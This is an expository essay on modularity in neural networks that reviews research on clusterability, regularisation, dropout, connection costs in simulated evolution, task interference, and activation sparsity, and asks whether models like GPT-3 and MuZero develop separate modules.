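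So the clusters depended on learning and not just on repeated updates. But these networks had only memorised noise, which has no general pattern to learn, and they were still at least as clusterable, relative to their copies, as the networks that had learned to read digits. Structural modularity can therefore develop in a network that doesn't generalise at all, which is a problem for the LessWrong post's thesis that modularity causes generalisation.

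Clusterability also depends on the task. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that 7 and 8 gave 5. A network can do this by identifying each digit separately and then combining the answers. For comparison, they trained networks to name the digit in images that showed the same digit twice. Before pruning, the gap between networks and shuffled copies was 0.44 for the sums and 0.06 for the identical pairs.

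That supports the idea that separable tasks produce separate clusters, but other tests were less clear. With pictures of clothes, the networks that did sums had a larger gap than the others but a slightly higher n-cut, so they were more clusterable only in the relative sense. In convolutional networks, where the two images were in separate input channels, the differences were small and few networks were more clusterable than all their copies.

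Training on a mixture of two unrelated tasks did not produce extra clusters either. The researchers mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. The n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. If each kind of picture had its own part of the network, one would expect the n-cut to be lower than both. Variety in the training data may therefore not be enough to produce modules in models like GPT-3, which handle many kinds of text.

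### Training a network to have clusters

Filan and colleagues also tried two modularity techniques, which show how much more clusterable a network can become when a developer aims for it.

The first was a regulariser that adds to the loss the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the matrix used for spectral clustering, so that training lowers them. Small eigenvalues indicate that a network is easy to divide. In the four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue is 0.2, and it would be 0 if the C–B connection were missing, because the network would then be in two separate pieces. The researchers tested the regulariser on small perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

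| Training | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| With the regulariser | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| With the regulariser, then pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The paper reports that the regulariser increased both absolute and relative clusterability with little loss of accuracy. The table supports this only in part. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the networks became harder to divide than their shuffled copies. With pruning, relative clusterability rose, but accuracy fell by almost four percentage points.

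The second technique changed only the starting weights. The researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. Then they trained the network as usual. Perceptrons trained on digits had an n-cut of 8.72, compared with 10.07 for shuffled copies. With pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled copies. Accuracy did not fall.

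So a perceptron can do its task equally well with much clearer clusters than ordinary training gives it. Ordinary training seems to produce less clear clusters because nothing in the loss rewards clear ones, not because the task prevents them. But a weaker version of the same technique had only a small effect in small convolutional networks, which after pruning were still harder to divide than their shuffled copies. It also did not make VGG easier to divide than its shuffled copies.

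### Clusters in language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, extended this work to language models. They examine one weight matrix at a time, meaning the connections between one layer of neurons and the next. Their measure of clusterability is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

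In the four-neuron example with clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, the squared weights are 16, 16 and 1, so C = 32/33, or about 0.97. Squaring makes heavy connections count for more, so only 3 per cent of the squared weight runs between the clusters, compared with 11 per cent of the unsquared weight. If the clusters are meaningless and equal in size, C should be about 1/k for k clusters.

Golechha and colleagues used a form of spectral clustering on ordinary networks and called the resulting clusters "highly enmeshed". A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6 with two clusters. The table gives their scores for Pythia-70m, an open language model with 70 million parameters, before and after they fine-tuned it (trained it further) to be modular.

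| Number of clusters | Chance | Ordinary Pythia-70m | After modular fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With four or more clusters, the ordinary model scored no better than chance. Taken at face value, this result means its weights have hardly any cluster structure.

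The method may have missed some structure, though. The published algorithm groups a matrix's input neurons and output neurons separately, and does not match each input group to the output group it shares the most weight with. Without this matching, even a matrix with clear clusters could score close to chance. Golechha and colleagues also don't compare their scores with those of shuffled weights, so the scores don't measure relative clusterability. The results are therefore weak evidence against modules in language models.

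Their fine-tuning method adds a reward for clusterability to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss − λC

Here λ sets how much clusterability matters relative to performance. The method divides each matrix into four equal blocks in advance instead of looking for natural clusters, and training moves the weight into those blocks. For Pythia-70m, two passes through a set of Wikipedia articles raised C from 0.24 to 0.97.

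In a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 (in which the count returns to 0 after 112), every component became completely clusterable. The network still solved the task and appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary network. Modular training hurt performance more in a version of Google's Gemma model with about a billion parameters, which did worse on chemistry questions than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

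Training for modularity did not make the clusters more specialised. Golechha and colleagues turned off one cluster to see whether the network needed it, and separately turned off all the others to see whether that cluster was enough by itself. In an image network trained to be modular, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in an ordinary image network also specialised in particular categories. In Gemma, clusters did not specialise in particular kinds of chemistry question, whether or not the model was trained to be modular.

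The evidence from GPT-2 is harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, most predictions in the modular version could be made by only one or two of the four clusters acting alone, while in the ordinary version three or four could often do so. An appendix describes the same graph in the opposite way, with three clusters often able to make a prediction alone in the modular version. The paper therefore leaves unclear whether modular training made GPT-2's clusters more or less specialised.

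Modular training had one clear benefit in the image network. The researchers removed connections one by one to find the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still recognise each category. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the modular one. Connections between the clusters made up at most about 1 per cent of the network's weights, so their removal by the new loss cannot alone explain the difference. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but the researchers did not look for them in language models because the search takes too much computation.

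### Connections through the residual stream

Filan and colleagues' method is hard to apply to a whole transformer such as GPT-3, because most of a transformer's neurons have no direct connections to each other. They affect each other through the residual stream, a long list of numbers that passes through all the layers. Neurons and attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, read from the stream and add their results back to it. To cluster these components, researchers first need to work out how strongly one affects another through the stream.

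Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights to calculate how strongly one component can influence another. Each neuron reads from the residual stream, which is a list of numbers, in one direction and writes to it in another. A direction is a pattern across those numbers. The coupling between an earlier neuron and a later one is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier one writes in and the direction the later one reads in. It runs from 0, when the directions are at right angles and the earlier neuron has no direct influence on the later one, to 1, when they lie along the same line and it can have a strong influence. For attention heads, which read and write in many directions at once, Wang uses a weighted average over all the pairs of directions.

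Wang applied this to seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including three sizes of GPT-2. In untrained models, the couplings between heads were at the level of chance. In trained models, 70 to 89 per cent of pairs of heads were coupled much more or much less strongly than chance would predict. In two models with public records of their training, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and unusually weak ones appeared only later.

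The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. Wang kept only the strongest couplings between them and divided them into five communities with a standard clustering algorithm, using no information about what any head did. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which let the model copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating what came next.

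Wang then tested whether this community had a specific function, using random sequences of tokens that appeared twice. An ordinary model predicts the second copy much better than the first. When Wang fixed the output of all 30 heads at its average, 94.7 per cent of this advantage disappeared. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed only 1.9 per cent. The five induction heads accounted for 60.8 per cent, so the community also included other heads that help with copying. Wang reports similar results in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

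This is the best evidence so far that clusters found from a language model's weights can match a function. It is also more relevant to GPT-3 than the evidence from image networks, because GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2. But Wang tested only one community and one ability, so it isn't known whether the other four communities have functions of their own, or whether damaging one of them would harm a different ability and leave copying intact, as a double dissociation would require. In the larger models, the community Wang tested sometimes contained more than half of the heads in a layer, which makes it less like a separate module.

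The result is also about attention heads, not neurons. Wang found about 141,000 pairs of neurons in the smallest GPT-2 with a coupling of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. But these were only about 0.02 per cent of all pairs, and most of the rest were at chance level. Wang did not divide the neurons into communities. Other studies have identified small groups of neurons that support particular behaviours. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found such groups in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

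None of this shows what caused the communities. Wang did not compare models trained with and without a regulariser, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with one, dropout. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on that model.

### Do the clusters have separate jobs?

Clustering by weights shows which parts of a network are strongly connected, but not what those parts do. Béna and Goodman found that a network can have a fairly high structural modularity score and almost no specialisation. Researchers therefore need a separate test to find out what the clusters do, which usually involves removing them.

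*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes an early test on a perceptron trained with dropout and pruning to recognise clothes. The researchers divided it into ten clusters and removed the part of each cluster that lay in a given layer. Some of these parts were clearly important, because removing them reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random groups of the same size. Many others were very small or made little difference. The paper says that it provides "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the clusters.

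*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan et al., 2021) repeated this kind of test on a wider range of image networks, again comparing clusters with random groups of neurons from the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were very important to the network's accuracy, but the average effect varied between networks. On average, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but less in ResNet-18 and a VGG trained on CIFAR-10.

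Hod and colleagues also generated images to excite all the neurons in a cluster at once. In most of the networks, this worked better for clusters than for random groups, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features. But the clusters did not specialise in particular categories of image. If anything, removing a cluster affected the different categories more evenly than removing a random group did. A cluster might handle a feature that many categories share, such as a texture, but this method cannot identify the feature.

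Separate functions may exist in a network without forming clusters. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) searched directly for the weights that an image network needs for one category and found sets whose removal sharply reduced accuracy on that category. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out that different functions often have to share information, so the parts that perform them may need strong connections. In that case, a high n-cut would not rule out functional modularity.

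Rescaling a neuron's weights can also change the n-cut without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if a neuron outputs its sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying its incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's answers the same. But its incoming weights are now 100 times as large relative to its outgoing ones, so the clustering algorithm may put the neuron in a different cluster. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks with their own regulariser, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular.

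## What in ordinary training could produce modules?

The best-supported cause of modules in ordinary training is interference, which arises when tasks share neurons but require different computations from them. Most of the evidence comes from small networks. The arguments that L2 penalties and dropout make networks modular are weaker, because both also favour spreading a computation over many connections. Simulated evolution reliably produces modules when connections are penalised, but the penalty in those experiments differs from an L2 penalty in an important way.

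### Do penalties on weights favour modules?

The LessWrong post *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* argues that L1 and L2 penalties discourage parameters that don't help the network enough to justify the penalty. Nearly all of a network's parameters are weights, so these penalties apply mostly to connections. A useless connection adds to the penalty without improving the network's answers, so training should weaken it. If the useless connections mostly run between groups of neurons, the groups will become more weakly connected to each other.

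However, an L2 penalty is smaller for many weak connections than for one strong one. Suppose ten neurons all carry the same signal and a later neuron must receive it at full strength. The signal can come from one of them through a weight of 1, or from all ten through weights of 0.1. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 in the first case and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 in the second, while the L1 penalty is 1 in both. So L2 weakens useless connections but spreads useful ones across more neurons, and some of the new connections may cross between groups.

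The two penalties also affect weak connections differently. An L2 penalty pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so a useless connection shrinks toward zero without reaching it. An L1 penalty pulls equally hard on weak and strong connections, so it can reduce a weight to exactly zero.

An L2 penalty can even be the same for a modular network and a thoroughly mixed one. Suppose a network must pass two signals, a for one task and b for another, through two neurons. In the separate arrangement, one neuron carries a and the other carries b, with a weight of 1 into and out of each. In the mixed arrangement, one neuron carries 0.71a + 0.71b and the other carries 0.71a − 0.71b. As in the earlier example of a + b and a − b, the sum and difference of the two outputs recover a and b, here with weights of 0.71.

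| Arrangement | Weights | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong connection | one of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten weak connections | ten of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two tasks, separate neurons | four of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two tasks, mixed neurons | eight of 0.71 | 4 | 5.7 |

L2 therefore does not push a network that starts out mixed towards separation, while L1 favours the separate version by a wide margin. The tie under L2 depends on neurons passing on their sums unchanged. If neurons output zero for negative sums, the mixed network loses the difference a − b whenever b is larger than a, and needs an extra neuron to carry it. The kind of neuron may therefore matter more than the L2 penalty, and experiments on networks trained on many tasks suggest that it does.

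The arithmetic helps explain why L2 made some of Filan and colleagues' image networks easier to divide into clusters and others harder. It doesn't explain why L1's effects were just as mixed in those experiments, since by this reasoning L1 should have done better.

### What weight decay does in language models

Weight decay seems to help language models mainly by changing how fast they learn. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, and they doubt that regularisation was the main benefit of GPT-3's weight decay.

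Their explanation uses the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. If you think of all the weights as one arrow, each training step moves its tip. A step of length 0.1 turns an arrow of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees and an arrow of length 5 by about 1.1 degrees. Weight decay keeps the arrow short, so each step changes the network more.

To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained their small GPT-2 without weight decay, but adjusted its learning rate during training so that the effective rate matched that of models trained with decay. The loss then followed the same course as in those models. This worked only when the computer stored numbers with 32-bit precision. With bfloat16, the less precise format that developers normally use for language models, the run without decay broke down partway through. So decay also helps keep training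 stable.

If a different learning rate can replace weight decay, the benefit of decay did not depend on removing useless connections. Decay may still affect modularity, since the researchers did not compare the models' structure.

They found something similar in image networks trained for many passes over their data. Some of these networks had the same training loss and overall weight size but made different numbers of errors on new images, depending on the learning rate earlier in training. Small weights were therefore not enough to explain good generalisation. They argue that weight decay combined with a high learning rate keeps some randomness in the training steps, which leads the network towards solutions that generalise better.

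A small experiment on a GPT-2-sized model also suggests that more decay is not always better. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32f* (2026), a later instalment of Thomas's series, reports one run at each of three decay settings, each with a single pass through the data and a constant learning rate. Loss on held-out text was 3.643 with a decay of 0.01, 3.692 with the usual 0.1, and 3.814 with 0.337. D'Angelo and colleagues, who lowered the learning rate during training, found that 0.1 and 0.3 both gave a lower final loss than no decay. These results are compatible if the best amount of decay depends on the learning rate, as the idea of an effective learning rate implies.

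### Does dropout produce modules or spread work around?

The argument for dropout in the LessWrong post is about redundancy. Dropout switches off neurons at random, so a network needs backups. The post compares this to an ant colony, which has specialists for nursing and foraging but also all-rounders that can take over when specialists die. It predicts that the best arrangement depends on how often parts fail:

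- If about 95 per cent of parts fail, they should all be interchangeable.
- If about 30 per cent fail, they should be moderately specialised and able to cover for each other.
- If none fail, they should be as specialised as possible.

A reader commented that one might expect the last case to be the most modular. The author replied that without failures, training can add connections that slightly improve performance but break up the modules. The idea comes from the biology textbook *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, which describes networks that start out modular and lose their modules as they evolve towards a fixed goal. On this view, dropout preserves the boundaries between parts by limiting how much they can rely on each other.

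The weak step is the post's claim that "redundant systems have to be modular". If ten neurons each do a tenth of every job, the network can lose any one of them and still perform every job reasonably well, but it has no modules.

Another reader suggested that dropout might work by penalising connections. The author made a good counter-argument that it could do the opposite, because a neuron might connect to more of the earlier neurons in case an important one is dropped.

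A calculation supports the hedging argument. Suppose dropout switches off each neuron half the time and doubles the output of the rest, so that the average stays the same. If a neuron receives a signal of 1 from one other neuron through a weight of 1, its input under dropout is either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If it receives the same signal from ten neurons through weights of 0.1, the variance is only 0.1. These figures match those for the L2 penalty, and dropout likewise favours spreading weight across many neurons.

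Yet dropout made Filan and colleagues' fully connected image networks easier to divide into clusters. Perhaps neurons that can substitute for each other tend to share inputs and outputs, which would make them a tightly connected group. The clusters would then be sets of near-duplicates and wouldn't necessarily do different jobs. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

### What happens when connections are costly?

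The post's other evidence comes from simulated evolution, in which a program makes randomly altered copies of the most successful networks over many generations. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether penalizing networks for their connections is enough to produce modules. Biologists had suspected it might be, because connections in a brain take up space and use energy.

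Their networks had a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and a network had to detect whether both sides contained an object. The task divides naturally in two, because a network can check each side separately and then combine the results. Each network had at most 14 neurons between the retina and the output.

Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials that selected networks only for correct answers, and 50 that also penalized their connections. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, with the neurons placed to minimize this sum. It affected selection only a quarter of the time, so correct answers mattered more. Each trial had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. The table gives medians, except for the percentage of trials.

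| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Selection for performance alone never separated the two sides, even though the task was easy to divide. To find out why, the researchers searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including those with high cost and low modularity, so modular networks had no performance advantage. However, nearly all of the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular, so adding a cost for connections pushed the population towards modules.

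Clune and colleagues also tried making each mutation ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. This did not produce modular networks, or even reduce the number of connections. Selection had to favour networks with fewer or shorter connections for modules to evolve.

The connection cost also raised Q on a task that had no natural parts because it required information from all eight pixels. The increase was smaller than on the divisible task, but it is another reason not to take structural modularity as evidence that modules do separate jobs. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs also arranged modules into hierarchies, in which larger modules contain smaller ones. Without a connection cost, no hierarchy evolved, even when the task was hierarchical.

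### Is an L2 penalty a connection cost?

The LessWrong post treats these experiments as evidence for L1 and L2 regularisation, but they used a different penalty. Clune and colleagues penalised the length of connections and, in a second version, their number, regardless of their strength. Weights in the main experiments could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a network could not reduce the penalty by replacing one strong connection with ten weak ones, only by removing connections.

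Unlike Clune and colleagues' connection cost, an L2 penalty is large for strong connections and almost zero for weak ones. The closest machine learning methods to their connection cost are pruning and an L1 penalty. OpenAI did not report using either for GPT-3, and DeepMind did not report using either for MuZero.

Neurons in an ordinary artificial network don't have positions either, so their connections have no length. Researchers have assigned lengths to the connections in networks that learn instead of evolving. Clune and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which such a network became more modular when its connections had to stay short, but a later researcher could not reproduce the effect with other learning methods.

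Whether modules evolve also depends on how weights change. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo et al., 2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a weight with mutations that multiply the weight by a random number. Adding produced modules only in special situations. Multiplying produced them when the goal itself was modular, because multiplication tends to keep small weights small. Gradient descent adds to weights or subtracts from them, so in this respect it resembles additive mutation. But its steps follow the slope of the loss and are far from random, so the comparison is loose. Results from simulated evolution may therefore not carry over to gradient descent.

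### Do changing goals produce modules?

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that simulated evolution can also produce modules when the goal switches every 20 generations between tasks that combine the same parts in different ways. In the retina example, the goal alternates between "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side". The networks became modular and adapted faster than networks evolved with a fixed goal, which were not modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

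Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost produced about as much modularity as switching goals did at its most effective, and considerably more than switching goals slowly did. Combining the two produced more modularity than either alone.

Changing goals don't always produce modularity, however. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of gene networks in which the target kept alternating, and modularity did not increase under any settings. The researchers suspected this was because the whole target changed each time, so they changed only half of it, but the networks still did not become modular.

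Ordinary training has little in common with the successful experiments. GPT-3 was trained throughout to predict the next token, on batches of millions of tokens from a mixture of sources. One batch might contain more computer code than the next, but training never switched to a new goal for long enough for the model to adapt. MuZero trained a separate network for each game, so the rules and the way to win stayed the same for each network, although the positions it learned from changed as it became a better player.

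### When tasks interfere with each other

The tasks themselves might produce modules without any regulariser or changing goal. If two tasks need opposite things from the same neurons, learning one makes the network worse at the other. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and task A needs w to be 1 while task B needs it to be −1. The errors on the two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². At w = 0, the gradient of task A pushes the weight up and the gradient of task B pushes it down equally hard, so training stops with an error of 1 on each task.

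If the network has a second weight and a signal that switches off a different weight during each task, each task can use its own weight, and both errors can fall to 0. But if both tasks need w to be 1, one weight works for both, and separating them brings no benefit. So if interference produces modules, we should expect modules for tasks that conflict and shared neurons for tasks that agree.

Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for modules in living things. Every cell of an animal has the same genes, but different genes must be active in different parts of its body. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner argue that modules arise when a gene network has to produce new patterns of activity without losing the old ones, because modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Unlike in Kashtan and Alon's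 experiments, no goal has to change over time. This is closer to GPT-3's situation, since one set of weights has to handle many kinds of text.

The effect may depend on how many connections a network has. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, which also studies simulated gene networks, reports that modularity rose when evolution selected for a second pattern of activity, and rose more in networks with fewer connections. GPT-3 and MuZero have dense layers, in which every neuron connects to many others, so the effect might be weaker in them.

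### Networks trained on many tasks

Artificial networks trained with gradient descent give more direct evidence. In a 2019 study, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks like those they normally give to monkeys, such as remembering where a light appeared or judging which of two signals is stronger. A separate input specified which task to do, and the tasks came in random order.

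The neuroscientists measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task, and grouped neurons that were active in the same tasks. One typical network had about 15 groups. Most groups corresponded to an operation that several tasks need rather than to a single task. For example, one group was active both in tasks that require comparing signals and in tasks that require remembering a signal first.

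They then removed groups of neurons to see what the network could no longer do. Two of the tasks presented the same two signals, but each required the network to judge a different one and ignore the other. Removing one group made the network fail only when it had to judge the first signal, and removing a second group made it fail only when it had to judge the second (a double dissociation). A third group took part in both tasks, and removing it harmed all the tasks that involve such judgements.

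These groups did not appear in every network. The researchers trained 256 networks with different settings, including four strengths of L1 penalty on the weights, one of which was zero. The number of groups ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest numbers that their method could return. The most important factor was the function that turns a neuron's sum into its output:

- With ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, or softplus, a smooth version of it, more than 80 per cent of the networks had more than five groups.
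- With tanh, which flattens out at both ends, or a version of tanh without negative outputs, about 80 per cent had the minimum of two.

The L1 penalty and the starting weights had much less influence. The researchers could not explain why the activation function mattered so much. The mixed arrangement of a and b suggests a partial explanation, because neurons that cannot output negative numbers have more difficulty carrying two signals in mixed form. But the version of tanh without negative outputs also produced few groups, so this can't fully explain the difference. Tanh networks may also divide their work between combinations of neurons, as Saha and colleagues found.

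The order of training also affected how clearly the networks separated tasks. Many more neurons served both judgement tasks when the networks learned tasks one after another, with a method that protects the weights needed for earlier tasks, than when they learned tasks in random order. GPT-3's training was more like the random order.

Image networks can also develop separate systems for tasks that could have shared one. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. A network trained on objects was poor at recognising faces, and one trained on faces was poor at recognising objects, so the two tasks need somewhat different features. A network trained on both developed largely separate systems for them, although nothing in its design required this. Other image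 categories separated to varying degrees. The human brain also has areas that respond mainly to faces, and Dobs and colleagues suggest that these may exist for the same reason.

### Networks can specialise without reusing their parts

Engineers like modules partly because they can use the same one in several places. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* tests whether trained networks also reuse modules. Róbert Csordás and colleagues first trained a network and froze its weights. They then trained a mask, which sets whether each weight is kept or deleted, on one part of the network's task. They added a small penalty for every weight kept, so that training would remove weights that part didn't need. The remaining weights are the network's module for that part of the task.

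In their first experiment, a network had to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and another input specified which to perform. The masks for adding and multiplying shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the network had partly separated the two operations. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation and set the input to request the other, a simple layered network still performed the operation whose weights remained. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, usually gave nonsensical answers, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

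In the second experiment, the researchers gave a network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained it to output a + b and c + d separately. An engineer would build one adder and use it twice. The table shows how accurately the layered network computed each sum after the researchers kept or deleted the weights for one sum.

| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
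| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The researchers gave the layered network one pair of numbers at a time, because it could not use one adder for two sums at once. It still learned addition twice, with two almost independent sets of weights. An LSTM could have used one adder for both sums, one after the other, but it also learned two separate adders.

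This is a clear double dissociation between two copies of the same function. Interference can't explain it, because the two sums never conflict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights would have to direct numbers to the adder and also do the adding, and nothing in a standard network pushes these two jobs into separate weights.

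They found a similar lack of reuse in LSTMs and transformers they trained on SCAN, a set of simple written commands that tests whether a model can combine words it knows in new ways. The networks had learned special weights for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to every combination. A network can therefore have separable parts without the general-purpose components that "module" suggests to an engineer.

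### When do tasks share and when do they separate?

Newer research is beginning to identify which tasks lead to shared representations and which lead to separate ones. A representation is the pattern of activity a network uses to stand for something, such as an object's colour. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi trained networks to answer many yes-or-no questions about the same underlying variables. The networks learned abstract representations, representing each variable in much the same way whatever the values of the others. This happened even when only a fraction of the questions were closely related to the variables. It also happened with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that DeepMind used for MuZero.

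An abstract representation serves many tasks at once, so training on more tasks can lead to more sharing. But *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi) reports that networks can develop modules when the correct response to the same input depends on the context. Both results fit the interference argument, because tasks that use the same variables in different ways can share a representation, while tasks that require different responses to the same input interfere with each other.

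*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports both shared and separate patterns of activity in the same networks. The researchers trained 20 networks on five tasks that involved choosing between options. In four of the tasks, the options appeared together, and the networks used largely the same patterns for all four. In the fifth, the options appeared one after another, so the networks had to remember the first, and they used nearly separate patterns for this task. These patterns span many neurons, so the same neurons may still have taken part in all five tasks.

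None of this theory yet predicts how a model as large as GPT-3 would be organised. The small networks were trained on a clear list of tasks, often with an input that named the current one. GPT-3 has to infer from the text itself whether it is French or computer code, and most texts require many abilities at once.

### Which causes were present in GPT-3 and MuZero?

The table compares the training of the two models with the causes that researchers have proposed.

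| Possible cause | GPT-3 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty or weight decay | Yes, but weak | Yes, and stronger |
| Dropout | Probably not | Apparently not |
| Cost for each connection, or pruning | None reported | None reported |
| Switching between goals | No | No |
| Tasks that may conflict | Many kinds of text in one model | Several predictions about a single game |
| Neurons with mostly non-negative outputs | Yes | Yes |

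Both models were trained with an L2 penalty or weight decay. Of the possible causes of modularity, this one has the least consistent support. It was strong enough to remove useless connections from MuZero's chess network, but not from GPT-3.

Interference is a more promising cause, and it was more likely in GPT-3 than in MuZero. The same word can need different continuations in different languages or kinds of text, which resembles the context-dependent tasks that produce modules in small networks. GPT-3's neurons also use a smoothed form of ReLU, similar to the functions that produced the most groups in the networks trained on 20 tasks. GPT-3's size may make modules less likely, because interference is less of a problem in a network with spare neurons. Such a network might still use separate neurons for each task, or it might have so little conflict between tasks that it doesn't need to separate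 them.

All of GPT-3's tasks also use tokens as both inputs and outputs. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, using the same inputs and outputs for every task led to sharing in the first and last layers and more separation in the middle layers. If GPT-3 behaves the same way, its middle layers are the most likely place to find modules.

Each MuZero network plays only one game, so it never has to keep chess apart from Go. But it must predict both the value of a position and the best move, and in Atari games the points as well. These predictions have separate outputs, which encouraged separate weights in small networks. They also depend on much of the same information about the position, which favors shared weights. It is therefore unclear whether interference between these predictions would lead MuZero to develop modules.

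## Do the neurons of language models work in separate groups?

In language models, neurons that help with the same kind of task tend to be active together, so researchers can sort them into groups. But these groups are much less separate than the word "module" suggests. Some are active for most inputs, and disturbing the most important groups harms many tasks. Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units to group, because one neuron can take part in several unrelated tasks.

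### How many neurons are active at once?

A transformer's attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of the model's parameters, and most studies of neuron groups are about the neurons in these layers. GPT-3 has 96 feed-forward layers with 49,152 neurons each, or about 4.7 million in total.

Each of these neurons reads from the residual stream, x, with one list of weights, w, and writes back to it with another, v. Its activation, a, is the weighted sum of x after the activation function, f, and the neuron adds v multiplied by a to the stream. Leaving out the constants, the whole layer computes

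output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where a₁ = f(w₁ · x) and so on.

With ReLU, a neuron whose sum is negative adds nothing, and removing it would make no difference for that token.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *MoEfication* that most inputs activate only a small share of the neurons in T5, a family of language models from Google. In a version with 700 million parameters, 90 per cent of inputs activated fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons. In a version with 3 billion, 80 per cent of inputs activated fewer than 3 per cent. About half the neurons are active in an untrained network, so the sparsity comes from training. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zero activations in a small language model also rose during training, from about 50 to 82 per cent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share was 93 per cent.

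GPT-3's smoothed form of ReLU gives small values where ReLU gives zero. According to *SparSEEty* (2026), exact zeros are negligible in models that don't use ReLU or a close variant. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of activations they could set to zero, smallest first, in several recent models while keeping 99 per cent of each model's accuracy. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, so GPT-3 is probably sparse in the looser sense that many of its activations hardly matter.

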